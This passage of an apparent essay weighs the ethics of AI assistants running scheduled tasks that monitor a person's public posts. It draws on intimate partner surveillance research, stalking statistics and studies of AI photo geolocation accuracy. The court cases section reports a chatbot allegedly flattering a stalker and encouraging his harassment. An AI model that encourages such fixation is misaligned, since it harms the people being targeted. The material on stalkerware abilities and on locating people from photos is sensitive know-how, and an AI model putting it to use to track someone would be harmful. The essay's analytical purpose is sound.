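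The running club posts its results so that members can congratulate each other and newcomers can turn up on Tuesday. When the assistant compiles them into an ongoing record of one woman's life for a man she has left, it changes who receives the information and the terms on which it is shared. Nissenbaum would treat that as a prima facie breach. She allows new practices to override old norms if they serve the purposes of the setting better, but his alerts don't serve the club's purposes.

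Nissenbaum's account has an advantage over the mosaic theory because it doesn't depend on a number of days. But it also makes duration less important than the view discussed in this section does. If he looks at the page once to find out where she will be on Tuesday, that flow of information is already wrong, while a clubmate who reads every post for ten years breaches no norm. Long watching matters to Nissenbaum mainly because it can turn club news into a file on one person.

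Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, start from the effort it takes to learn about someone, as the legal idea of practical obscurity does. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), they argue that people reasonably rely on information about them being hard to find or understand. In earlier work, Hartzog and Fred Stutzman wrote that the obscurity of online information depends on whether a search engine can find it, whether anyone can open it, whether it identifies the person, and whether an outsider can make sense of it.

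The runner's posts are easy to open but may be obscure in other ways. The results may give only an initial and a surname, and "usual place, 6.30" means nothing to a stranger. If her former partner already knows her club and her friends, she had lost most of that protection before he had an assistant. Only the tedium of looking every day still protected her, and the assistant has removed it. If he doesn't know which club she belongs to, the search that finds it damages her obscurity more than any later check.

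Ginsburg's test and both of these accounts share a difficulty because they all rely on what people expect or are used to. If monitoring tasks become common, the chance that somebody is reading all the runner's posts will no longer be "essentially nil", and perhaps she will have no right to be surprised. Kagan gave a possible reply in her opinion when she wrote that new technology should not transform what people "had reasonably thought they could withhold from the Government." The same can be said about former partners, but somebody has to decide which old expectations were worth keeping, and counting how many people still hold them won't settle that.

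### What this means for a monitoring task

On this view, a monitoring task deserves more suspicion than the same number of casual visits, because it is built to notice what casual visitors miss, such as a departure from the person's routine. A task that carries notes from one run to the next also compiles its observations, and if each run starts afresh, as in Grok, the user can still compile them from the saved results.

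The view counts against one-off searches more than it first appears to. The club's old results may go back six years, and a single request to summarise everything they show about one woman could reveal more about her in ten minutes than two months of daily checks. The police in *Carpenter* could likewise reconstruct a past that nobody had been watching. Kagan made a related point about *Chatrie*, that a short extract is not a small intrusion if the person choosing it can pick from an all-encompassing database. So anyone who accepts the aggregation argument should object to compiling a record of a person's life, however long it takes.

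Unlike a single search, a monitoring task also covers what a person does later. After a one-off search, the runner can join another club or ask this one to leave her out of the photos, and what the man who searched for her knows slowly goes out of date. If a task keeps searching, she can't count on these changes to make her obscure again, and she may not know that she needs to make them.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the club secretary reads every post for ten years to write the club's history. The secretary would know far more about the runner's habits than her former partner does, but hardly anyone would think the secretary had wronged the runner.

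## The view that purpose and relationship decide

The club secretary and the runner's former partner differ in their relationship to her and in why they read her posts. Researchers and advocates who work with survivors of domestic abuse think such facts decide whether the monitoring is acceptable, and that it matters less whether the posts were public or how long the watching lasted. In their view, the same act can be care from a father, accountability from a reporter and control from an ex-husband.

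The view grew out of interviews with survivors and studies of spying software, so its vocabulary differs from the courts'. Its main term is intimate partner surveillance, which means monitoring a current or former partner without that person's free consent. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Developing a Spectrum of Gendered Surveillance-Facilitated Targeting* gives the example of an app that shows friends each other's locations. The app is legitimate if everyone on it agreed, and a gross intrusion if somebody switched on the tracking without telling the person tracked, even though the software does the same thing in both cases.

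Nearly all of this research concerns phones and private accounts, but a monitoring task that reads public pages doesn't need access to either. The research is therefore better evidence about why people watch each other than about how they would do it with an AI assistant.

### Apps with two uses

In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues studied what an abuser would find when searching for ways to spy on a partner. They started with searches an abuser might make, entered the search engine's suggestions as new searches until nothing new came up, and spent three months examining the apps they found in Google's store. A few were overt spyware. Most had a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child or an employee, but could also be used to spy on a partner.

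The researchers then wrote to the customer support staff of several apps, posing as abusers, and some of the staff condoned the plan. So a company sometimes knows the user's purpose and may still not care.

They also tried 40 apps that promised to detect spyware, and none was adequate, because none treated dual-use apps as a threat. This is roughly what the relationship view would predict. A scanner can detect that an app reports a phone's location every few minutes, but it cannot determine from the app's code whether the phone belongs to the user's nine-year-old or to his girlfriend.

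When Chatterjee and colleagues reported their findings, Google tightened its enforcement against apps for tracking one's partner. It kept apps for tracking one's children, and the researchers agreed that dual-use apps should stay. Google could apply this rule about relationships without knowing any user's motives, but a developer can get around it by changing an app's label. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), which compares parental-control apps from official stores with those installed from elsewhere, cites earlier work by Molnar and Harkin, who found several apps that advertised child monitoring and also promoted spying on partners. Child monitoring is a real use of such apps as well as a cover, and *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) notes that they are easy to get precisely because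 people have legitimate reasons to want them.

A phone's operating system might seem a better place to stop abuse than an app store. Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, tested that hope on 8,421 samples of Android stalkerware, meaning apps for secretly spying on someone through their phone, which an anti-stalkerware coalition had collected up to December 2022. About 91% could track location. About 12% could also register when the phone entered or left a chosen area, which is close to what a monitoring task does. Over the years Google had given Android users much finer control over what apps may see, yet the researchers found little evidence that stalkerware had lost any abilities. (They expected more from Android 14, which came too late for the study.)

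Part of their explanation is that Google can't remove features that disabled users depend on, even though stalkerware exploits them. The other part is that a permission prompt protects the phone's owner only if the owner is the one reading it, and an abusive partner can often pick up the phone and approve everything himself. Even a victim who finds the app may not dare to remove it. An assistant that reads a woman's public posts doesn't access her phone, so she gets no prompt.

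### How watchers justify it

Until 2020 most research on intimate partner surveillance relied on survivors' accounts. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) instead studied five online forums where people discussed monitoring their partners, three of them devoted to infidelity. They classified 750 threads by hand and judged 370 relevant.

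Their classification has four categories. Some methods need physical access to the partner's devices or surroundings, and some work at a distance, for example through accounts the couple share. The other two don't depend on technical tools in the same way, since a poster could coerce or trick the partner into giving access, or pay somebody else to do the watching. A scheduled task that follows public posts would count as watching at a distance, though it also resembles hiring an investigator, since the user delegates the work and waits for a report.

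Some posters explicitly wanted to monitor someone continuously, not just to settle a suspicion. The forum discussions escalated the surveillance in about a third of the relevant threads.

The posters' usual justification was infidelity, proven or suspected. A companion study by Bellini and colleagues, *So-called privacy breeds evil*, examined 556 stories of surveillance from such forums. Many posters boasted or advised others on avoiding detection, and they used their stories to make what they had done look legitimate. The researchers described four stages in how a person's approach to surveillance changes, hoping to find moments when someone could safely intervene. The stories are anonymous and can't be checked, and people who post on infidelity forums are hardly typical of couples, but the stories are very good evidence of how people who monitor their partners defend it.

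They are also awkward for a view that judges watching by its purpose. Many of these people evidently thought their purpose was good, because they had been lied to, or believed they had, and wanted the truth. If a sincere and sympathetic reason were enough to justify watching someone, much intimate partner surveillance would be acceptable.

Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, mention a governor of Alabama whose texts to his lover also appeared on his wife's iPad. People tend to feel that he deserved to be found out, but Levy and Schneier argue that a privacy analysis should be agnostic about what the watching uncovers. An affair may give a spouse a reason to leave or to shout, but it doesn't give them the authority over another adult that a parent has over a small child. So the "purpose" in this view has to be one that the watcher's role entitles them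 to pursue, and being betrayed doesn't entitle a husband to track his wife's movements.

### Why partners defeat ordinary security

Levy and Schneier describe how a partner or relative breaks the assumptions that security engineers usually make about attackers. Engineers imagine a stranger in another place who doesn't know the name of the victim's first pet, gives up when the effort exceeds the reward, and can be shut out with a new password. A partner or relative knows the answers to the security questions and may live in the same house. One who acts out of love or jealousy also won't give up when an ordinary thief would. Schneier recalls that as a child he opened a combination padlock at home by trying the numbers. Ten thousand combinations might deter a burglar, but he had time to spare that day. A monitoring task lets any user be that persistent, because it keeps checking on the user's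 behalf.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) documented the same problems in New York City through 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviews with 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. All the survivors were women and almost all had left the abuser, so the study shows little about men or about couples still together. Few of the attacks needed any skill. The typical abuser was a "UI-bound adversary", the paper's term for a person who logs in normally and uses the ordinary buttons. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone. In at least ten cases, an abuser had given a phone to a child the couple shared. This let him keep learning about the household after the separation, and the mother might have no right to take the phone away.

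Some of the methods Freed and colleagues found need no access to the victim's accounts. Abusers whom a victim had blocked looked at the pages of mutual friends, who often didn't know about the abuse and unintentionally revealed news about her. An assistant could check those pages too, and a former partner would know which friends to name.

A partner can also coerce consent. Twenty-eight participants in the New York study described victims who had shared passwords while the relationship was good, to show they could be trusted. When it turned bad, abusers often demanded passwords with threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house." Tseng and colleagues found forum users recommending a softer approach, pressing the partner to grant "total access". A partner who agrees to that may be trying to repair the marriage, or may have nowhere else to live. The agreement looks the same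 in both cases, and an assistant connected to the shared accounts would work equally well.

Consent given under this sort of pressure is also hard to withdraw. Levy and Schneier point out that cutting off an abuser's access can be the worst thing a victim can do, because it signals that she distrusts him and may have something to hide. They criticise Apple for announcing in a couple's message thread that one of them has stopped sharing her location. Victims' advocates sometimes advise a woman to leave the abuser's access in place for a while, and an outsider who saw the sharing still on would reasonably conclude that she didn't mind.

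Sometimes the watcher is also the person whose consent is legally required. When a nursing-home resident has dementia, a representative usually decides whether to allow a camera in her room, and that representative is most often the relative who wants it. Several American states regulate these cameras, and most of their laws treat the relative's wishes as the resident's own. The two may well match, but in one study adult children consistently liked monitoring technology more than their elderly mothers did, and typically thought they could persuade their mothers to accept it.

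### The same task in different hands

Suppose two mothers give an assistant the same instruction: "Read my fifteen-year-old daughter's public posts every evening and tell me if she mentions anyone new." An adult stranger has been writing to the first mother's daughter. The girl knows about the task, and her mother plans to delete it when the trouble is over. The second mother wants to find out whom her daughter is dating so she can forbid it, and she hasn't told her daughter about the task.

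Watching a teenager is normal, at least in the United States. Levy and Schneier cite a Pew survey in which most parents checked their teenagers' browsing histories and social media profiles, and 16% tracked their phones' locations. Parents also face pressure to watch their children, since prosecutors have charged mothers with endangerment for letting children play in a park unsupervised. But the same habits can become controlling. Levy and Schneier write that "the line between watching and watching over is a blurry one," and Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Privacy and Anti-Security Advice on TikTok*, studied the surveillance of children alongside the surveillance of partners.

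People who hold this view have a favourite example of an acceptable monitoring tool, License+, an app for the parents of new drivers. It showed only which city the teenager was in, and it stopped after 100 hours. That is enough to coach a beginner, but it would be nearly useless to a parent who wanted to know whose house the car was parked outside, so the limits are some evidence of the purpose of the monitoring.

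In a harder pair of cases, a woman has left a violent man and moved to another town. Every morning her assistant reads his public posts and alerts her if he seems to have come anywhere near. He has set up the same task with her name in it. Both tasks are fine if public posts are open to everyone, and equally suspect if long observation is the wrong. Yet hardly anybody would judge them alike, because she is trying to avoid him and he is trying to find her. This pair is the best argument for the relationship view, since only that view accounts for the difference.

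It also shows how demanding the view is to apply. He may describe her as the dangerous one, and may believe it. A court order would help settle the question, and 30 participants in the New York study said victims often seek one, but many frightened people have no order or had one that expired.

Finally, imagine a singer who chairs a children's charity from which money has gone missing. A reporter has an assistant collect all the singer's public statements and appearances. So does a fan who is convinced that her songs contain messages to him. The reporter answers to an editor and will publish what she learns, so the singer can dispute it. Nobody supervises the fan, and he may use the results to wait outside a stage door. But as with the minister, the reporter's reasons cover only the public role. If the task starts to report which gym the singer uses, the reporter has no more justification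 for having that information than the fan does.

### Whether anyone can see a purpose

The obvious objection is that purposes can't be seen and are easy to invent. A stalker can type "I'm worried about my daughter" as easily as a parent can. Judge Sentelle made a similar complaint in *Jones* about relying on an observer's intentions. Some watchers also couldn't name a single purpose even if they tried to answer honestly. Levy and Schneier imagine a husband who wants to know when his wife is on her way home so that he can start dinner, and also to be sure she isn't near a certain person's house. Asking which of these is his real purpose probably won't produce a useful answer.

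Purposes also change, which matters more for a scheduled task than for a search. A woman and her partner might agree that his assistant should follow her posts while she travels alone. If they separate and nobody deletes the task, it keeps running under an instruction that was harmless when he wrote it. Levy and Schneier recommend that systems periodically prompt people to confirm that they still want to share their information. Here the prompt would have to go to her, and a task that reads public pages has no way to send it.

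Defenders of the view can reply that applying it doesn't require reading minds, because whether the watched person agreed, whether she knows, and whether the watcher could punish her for objecting are all facts about the world. Norway, for instance, publishes everyone's salary but lets people see who has looked theirs up. Levy and Schneier like this arrangement because the information stays open while embarrassment discourages some people from looking. They think watching in secret makes the problem worse, but they don't think notice solves it. The husband with the dinner can pass this kind of test if his wife knows about the task and could end it without a row.

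The reply works well for spouses and for parents of teenagers. Whether the monitored person was told is enough to distinguish the two mothers. Consent is less helpful there, because a parent can usually consent on a child's behalf. Between adults, consent counts only if the person could have refused without serious consequences. A wife who depends on her husband for her phone and her rent may say yes to anything. The question about power therefore has to come before the question about consent, or abusers will justify monitoring by getting the other person to agree to it.

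The rule works badly for the survivor and the reporter. Neither has the watched person's agreement, and asking for it would be dangerous for the survivor, since a violent man who learns that she checks his posts every morning may come to her door. If consent and notice decided the matter, the rule would forbid her task, even though she is the person the view is most meant to protect. Only the question of power can justify her task, and power has to mean something like who has reason to be afraid of whom. If it meant wealth or status, the rule would also excuse the fan, who has much less of both than the singer.

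The history between two people is still a fact rather than a state of mind, and people do find it out. A caseworker who talks to a woman for an hour, asks what happened and looks at the messages will usually get it right. A provider that receives only an instruction with a name in it has much less to go on, and what an assistant could infer from that is a separate problem. But somebody can at least check a claim about history. If a man says that a court has ordered his former wife to stay away from him, somebody can find out whether the order exists, whereas nobody can disprove his claim that he is worried.

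## Whether repeated watching does more harm than a single search

A man who searches for his former wife once, finds nothing and gives up has done her little harm, whatever his reasons. If an assistant repeats the search every morning for a year, he is more likely to find her. Some people will see nothing wrong with the repetition if a single search is permitted, while those who object to prolonged observation will say the repetition is what makes the searching wrong.

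Repeated watching could do more harm than a single search in four ways. The task could catch information that is online only briefly, find the person being watched again after a move, or teach the watcher that person's routine. It could also keep the watcher fixated when he might otherwise have lost interest. The evidence is uneven, since the first claim rests mostly on arithmetic and the last on a few studies of people after break-ups.

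### Information that is online only briefly

An invented example shows how much repetition can matter. Six times a year, a venue's website posts a notice showing where a woman is teaching a workshop. Each notice stays up for two days, and no two overlap. One search on a random day therefore has about a 3% chance of finding a notice (12 days out of 365).

A weekly check has a 2-in-7 chance of catching any one notice. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing all six notices is (5/7)⁶, or about 13%. A daily check finds all six, while a weekly check has about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

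| Checks over the year | Chance of finding at least one notice | Average number of notices found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 0.03 |
| Monthly | 34% | 0.4 |
| Weekly | 87% | 1.7 |
| Daily | 100% | 6 |

The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If she taught only at weekends, a weekly task would catch every notice or none, depending on the day it ran. If that day were chosen at random, the task would still catch 1.7 notices on average, but its chance of catching any would fall to 2 in 7, or 29%.

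The example also assumes that the notices are taken down. If the venues leave old pages online, a single search finds every notice so far, and the daily check mostly adds speed. Much of what people post stays up for years, so the arithmetic applies only to deleted posts and short-lived listings. But speed can matter a great deal, because someone who gets an alert the day a notice goes up learns where she will be the next day, rather than only where she has been.

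A real task would also make mistakes, and would make more of them the more often it ran. If each daily run had a 1-in-200 chance of mistaking another woman for her, the watcher would get nearly two false alerts a year on average, and he might turn up at the wrong woman's workshop.

### New addresses and old routines

People who know that someone is stalking them often change something about their lives. In a 2019 US survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which about 105,000 people completed, about 24% of stalking victims had changed their day-to-day activities to protect themselves or stop the behaviour, and 27% had changed personal information (Office on Violence Against Women, 2022).

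A one-off search goes out of date after such changes, as it does when the runner joins another club, but a monitoring task does not. A new employer's staff page may be the most useful thing the task finds. Someone who searched by hand twice a year would probably find that page too, but only after some months, and only if they kept looking.

Routines give only limited support to the claim that repeated watching does more harm than a single search. SPARC's *Technology-Facilitated Stalking Behaviors*, a guide from an American resource centre on stalking, lists monitoring a victim's schedule, work and means of transport as forms of surveillance, which it calls the most commonly identified stalking tactic. But a former partner often knows the routine already, and if a club lists "Tuesdays at 6.30" online, anyone can find it in a single search. Repeated watching reveals most when the routine isn't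 published and an observer has to piece it together over time, sometimes from photos. A former partner would probably use repeated watching mainly to correct what he already knows.

### How long stalking lasts

About 1.3% of US residents aged 16 or older, or 3.4 million people, were stalked in the 12 months before the 2019 survey. Four in five of them reported some stalking with technology, a category that includes unwanted calls and texts. Of that group, 32% said the stalker monitored their activities through social media, 22% said the stalker spied on them with devices such as cameras or with monitoring software, and 14% said the stalker tracked their whereabouts electronically.

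The *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses newer data from 2023 and 2024. It estimates that 22.5% of American women and 9.7% of men have experienced stalking at some point. These are lifetime figures, so they don't show a rise since 2019. According to CDC's *About Stalking*, 78% of the female victims and 76% of the male victims said that someone had followed, watched or spied on them. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT had scheduled tasks.

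In the 2019 survey, 18% of victims said the stalking had lasted less than a month, 44% said between a month and a year, and 24% said two years or more. Stalking by partners seems to last longer. SPARC's *Stalking & Intimate Partner Violence* gives an average of about 2.2 years, compared with just over one year for other cases.

Those durations are approximate. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Stalking Victimization, 2016*, more than a quarter of victims were still being stalked when they were interviewed, so the survey recorded only part of the length of those cases. The survey also overrepresents long cases, because asking about the past 12 months is more likely to catch a three-year case than a three-week one, just as a weekly check is more likely to catch a notice that stays up longer. The 24% is therefore not the share of new cases that will last two years.

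Still, many stalkers evidently persist for years without an assistant's help. The surveys rarely include people who quietly read a former partner's posts for three weeks and then get bored, so they can't show how many half-hearted watchers would continue if they had a monitoring task.

### The link to violence

Stalking often accompanies serious violence. The National Network to End Domestic Violence reports in *National Stalking Awareness Month and Day of Action #SparkleAgainstStalking* that victims of partner violence are three times as likely to be murdered if their abusers stalk them. The organization also considers a stalker's use of technology a risk factor for escalation. According to SPARC's fact sheet *Stalking & Intimate Partner Violence* (2023), stalking after a separation may increase the risk of violence.

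These correlations can't show that watching somebody for longer makes an attack more likely. A man who is prepared to kill his former wife is presumably also more likely to stalk her, so the stalking may be a sign of the danger rather than its cause. Stalking also usually includes more than watching. He may threaten her, ring her at work and wait outside her door, so a figure for stalking as a whole doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reading her posts.

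The 2019 survey's figures on fear have the same problem. Among victims stalked both in person and with technology, 67% feared that the stalker would kill or physically harm them, compared with 30% of those stalked only with technology. But a former partner was responsible in 28% of the combined cases and only 12% of the technology-only cases, and fear of that particular person may explain some of the gap. The gap therefore doesn't show that remote watching alone is fairly harmless.

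To isolate the effect of duration, researchers would need to compare watchers who differed only in how long they had watched. None of these figures comes from such a comparison. They are more useful for assessing danger in a single case. An advocate who hears that a violent man has started tracking his former wife should take it seriously, whether the tracking causes the danger or is a sign of it.

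### What watching does to the watcher

Most people who look up a former partner never become stalkers, but looking may still be bad for them. The psychologist Tara Marshall surveyed 464 people for *Facebook Surveillance of Former Romantic Partners* (2012). Those who monitored a former partner's Facebook page more were more distressed about the break-up, longed for the person more and reported less personal growth, even after she allowed for offline contact, personality and features of the relationship.

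Participants who were still Facebook friends with their former partner reported less longing and fewer negative feelings than those who were not, which doesn't fit the idea that any exposure hurts. Perhaps people stay friends online when the break-up was already bearable.

The same doubt applies to the main finding. Watching may prolong distress, but distressed people may also watch more, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two. So in work published in 2025, Marshall followed people over time, for several months in one study and through daily diaries in another. More exposure to a former partner on social media again went with more distress, even among people who had come across the posts without looking for them.

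Measuring people repeatedly is better than measuring them once, but it still isn't an experiment. A bad day can make someone both miserable and curious, even if the looking doesn't cause the misery. The evidence makes it fairly plausible that watching slows recovery, but doesn't show by how much. It also comes from people who did the looking themselves rather than having an AI agent do it.

An alert is partly like looking on purpose and partly like coming across a post by accident. The user may have asked for it two months ago, on a bad evening, and it arrives in the middle of a working day when he had not been thinking about the person being monitored. On the other hand, someone who used to check a profile twenty times a day might stop if he trusted the assistant to tell him about anything new. He would then see one alert a month instead of making six hundred visits.

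Which effect is larger probably depends on what the user wants from the task. A survivor watching for signs that a violent man is coming near hopes to hear nothing, and each quiet week lets her think about something else, although silence doesn't prove he is staying away because the assistant can miss things. A man who longs for his former partner gets nothing from a quiet week, because he hopes for news, and an occasional alert rewards him for waiting. Psychologists have found that unpredictable rewards can sustain a habit for longer than regular ones, and the alerts from a task that finds something six times a year are hard to predict. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that alerts about former partners have this effect.

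Adults' right to decide for themselves what to be told is a good reason to allow alerts about a novelist's tour dates. It is a weaker reason when the alerts sustain an interest the user would rather lose, as someone trying to get over a marriage usually would. If a man asks for alerts about his ex-wife, his request doesn't show that they are good for him. His choice also affects her, and she may need him to lose interest more than he does.

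### What chatbots did in the known cases

The fullest public record of a stalker's reliance on an AI assistant concerns Brett Dadig, an aspiring influencer from Whitehall, near Pittsburgh. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes how he harassed 11 women from five states between May and November 2025. He came uninvited to their homes and workplaces, followed them from work, and posted their photos, names and locations online. When gyms banned him and people in one city reported him to the police, he moved on to another city.

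According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, one victim, who worked at a Pilates studio, obtained several emergency protective orders, which her stalker violated. She moved out of her home, lost sleep and worked fewer hours because she feared he would come to the studio.

Dadig told his podcast audience that ChatGPT was his "therapist" and "best friend". The indictment, as Court Watch quotes it, includes these claims about what it told him:

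- He should continue the podcast, because it was creating "haters" and that meant he could make money from it.
- God's plan for him was to build a "platform", and the haters were sharpening him.
- He might meet his future wife at a gym.
- He should keep messaging women and go to places where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities.

In *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office wrote that the defendant relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms. The indictment, quoted in Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, also alleged that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior".

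Much of this is Dadig's own account of the conversations, and he may have picked out the flattering parts. Even if his account is accurate, ChatGPT gave him encouragement and general advice about where to meet women. Dadig found and followed the women himself, and in the quoted passages ChatGPT doesn't search for a particular woman, follow anyone's posts or run on a schedule.

He pleaded guilty in March 2026. TribLive reported that his lawyer told the court he had been severely mentally ill at the time, with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). His illness makes it hard to say how much difference the chatbot made. It didn't find anyone for him, so if it contributed, it did so by encouraging his fixation.

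The second case is closer to monitoring. Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he was going to kill his former girlfriend. He also claimed to be watching her schedule, according to El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia* (2026). 박's Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) adds that he had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, and that he described a plan to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, which led to his arrest. He reached a plea deal on charges that included cyberstalking, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), and the court gave him eight years' probation. In these accounts too, the man collected the information himself and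 then told the chatbot about it.

In Ohio, James Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking and to charges over sexual forgeries and obscene images of children. WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) reports that the case involved former partners and that he was accused of using AI to generate the obscene material. It does not report that he used AI to monitor anyone.

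No documented case of a stalker using a scheduled AI task has come to light, but this is weak evidence that nobody has done it. ChatGPT has had a separate type of task for monitoring only since June 2026, while Dadig's case took almost a year from the first charges to a sentence. Only 29% of stalking victims in the 2019 survey had reported the stalking to the police, and victims can't report a task they don't know about. For now, any estimate of the harm these tasks do has to be based on older kinds of watching.

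### When one search is enough

A single search can give a stalker enough information to attack someone, without any further monitoring. In 1989 Robert Bardo, a fan who had been obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer for years, paid a private detective to find her address. The detective got it from California's motor vehicle records, and Bardo went to her door and shot her.

A home address is dangerous partly because most people can't move every time somebody finds out where they live, so the result of one search stays useful for months or years. A single search that reveals the address of a woman in hiding is worse than a year of alerts about her race times, and judging requests by duration alone would rank the two wrongly.

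Schaeffer's murder shows that a fixation can last without regular updates on where the person is. Refusing monitoring tasks while still answering one-off requests for addresses can therefore be expected to provide only limited safety. The case doesn't show that persistence is harmless, since years of fixation came before the search.

The other problem with the claim that long watching is worse is that the watched person may never feel anything. The surveys don't help here because they define stalking partly by fear or distress. The 2019 survey counted repeated behaviour only if it caused fear or substantial distress, or would have frightened a reasonable person, and many stalking laws use a similar test. CDC also describes stalking as causing fear or concern for safety. Its finding that 98.7% of female victims felt afraid, threatened or concerned is therefore due in large part to the definition.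 The 32% who reported monitoring through social media had likewise found out about it or at least suspected it.

Unnoticed watching can still do harm. A man who has an agent send him his former wife's posts may act on what he learns, and the months of undetected watching will have made that possible. She may also discover the task later. If she learns in December that he has received every post since January, she has to go back over a year of posts and wonder what he made of them.

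The runner can lose something even if she never finds out she is being monitored. Had she known who was reading her club's page, she might have skipped the Tuesday runs or asked the club to take down its photos. She made those choices with a false idea of her audience, and she made more of them the longer the task ran. But if the man monitoring her never acts on the alerts or tells anyone about them, and she would have changed nothing had she known, it is hard to say what harm he has done her. The case that he still wronged her then needs a reason that doesn't depend on harm, such as Nissenbaum's claim that he has broken the terms on which the club shared its news.

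## What a series of posts and photos reveals about where a person is

The runner's club publishes the time and place of its Tuesday session, so her former partner can look up when and where to find her. Most posts reveal less. For example, a woman who has moved to escape someone may post a photo of a loaf she has baked or a friend's dog on a pavement, and deliberately leave out the town. Whether a monitoring task can still find her depends on how much software can infer from her posts.

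Image geolocation means working out where a photo was taken using only what it shows. People did this by eye long before AI models could. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 case of a man who worked out where a Japanese pop idol lived from her public selfies and then assaulted her. This must have taken him patience and a good eye, but a watcher with a current AI model needs much less of either.

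### Broad features and small details

Phones often store coordinates in a photo's hidden metadata. Deleting the metadata doesn't hide the location, because a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text, can compare the scene with what it learned in training about how places look. Plants, light, terrain and building styles narrow the search to a region, and small details, such as a shop sign or an unusual lamp post, then identify the spot.

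*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of Google's Gemini-3-Flash on photos it had located correctly. When the model came within 1 km, its reasoning cited signs for 69.2% of the photos and small street fixtures for 65.7%. When it got only the region right, it mostly cited the type of environment, the plants and the climate. A model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of how it reached an answer, but the paper also found that changing a few small details usually made the model miss, which is better evidence that those details matter.

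Details that are common on their own can reveal a location in combination. One photo in the study showed a shopping street with three chain stores. Each chain has branches in many places, but the model identified a development in Austin, Texas, that had all three. Cropping out a street sign is often not enough, because the remaining details may still fit only one place.

The region is much easier to identify than the street. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports tests in which models could move through street scenes before answering. Depending on the model, they named the right country 52% to 81% of the time and the right city 14% to 50% of the time.

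### How often one photo is enough

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of the danger to private people. Doxing means exposing someone's private details, such as a home address, against their wishes. The researchers took 500 photos in California with iPhones, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They asked 13 AI models and 268 people to work out where the photos were taken. The people were used to searching the internet but had little or no experience of locating photos. They came within 564 metres, the radius California law uses to define a "precise" location, for 6% of the photos. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for 17.4%, or 22% when it could make three guesses. Photos taken in and around homes were harder to locate than portraits in public places, and scenes visible only as reflections in car bodies and glass were hardest.

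Shi and colleagues then extended the search worldwide, using 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six regions and leaving out famous landmarks and obvious giveaways. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of them within 1 km and 58.48% within 25 km. Half of its guesses were off by less than 9.3 km, but a few very large errors raised the average to 521 km. The researchers put the cost at about 17 cents a photo, though their total bill of $95.38 works out to about 18. At that price, checking one photo a day for a year would cost around $65.

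Those results came from a set-up that the researchers designed for the purpose. With GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the same set-up reached 16.95% within 1 km, compared with 7.62% for a plain request. Someone who simply asks an assistant about a photo may therefore do much worse than the headline figure.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are better at working out where a photo was taken. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a plain request to test Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol in October and November 2026. The models came within 1 km for 24.34% and 17.17%, respectively, of 4,536 photos from the sharing site Flickr, but for 6.96% and 6.08% of 5,000 street-view images. The kind of photo evidently matters a great deal, so comparing a new model on one collection with an old model on another is a poor way to measure progress. A more expensive model isn't always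 more precise, either. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Pro came within 500 metres for 11.1% of the photos in a test set, while Gemini-3.0-Flash, from Google's cheaper line, did so for 14.9%.

| Test | Photos | Model | Distance | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 500 from California | GPT-5 | 564 m | 17% |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 outdoor, worldwide | Gemini-3-Flash | 1 km | 26% |
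| Jiang and colleagues | 4,536 from Flickr | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 1 km | 24% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5,000 street-view | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 1 km | 7% |

A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can include thousands of homes. That may not help a stranger much, but a former partner who would recognise her car could drive around the area in an afternoon. He would also know more about her than these tests allow for. Shi and colleagues assume a watcher who has only the picture, with no caption, no posting history and no idea who the person is. A former partner who knows that she moved to Yorkshire can rule out any guess in Spain, so the published rates are probably too low for him on photos of this kind.

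They are probably too high for her feed as a whole. All 525 photos were taken outdoors, and a photo of a loaf on a kitchen counter shows no street signs or vegetation. Even a correct placement shows only where she took the photo, which may be a holiday beach rather than her home.

### Changing a photo before posting it

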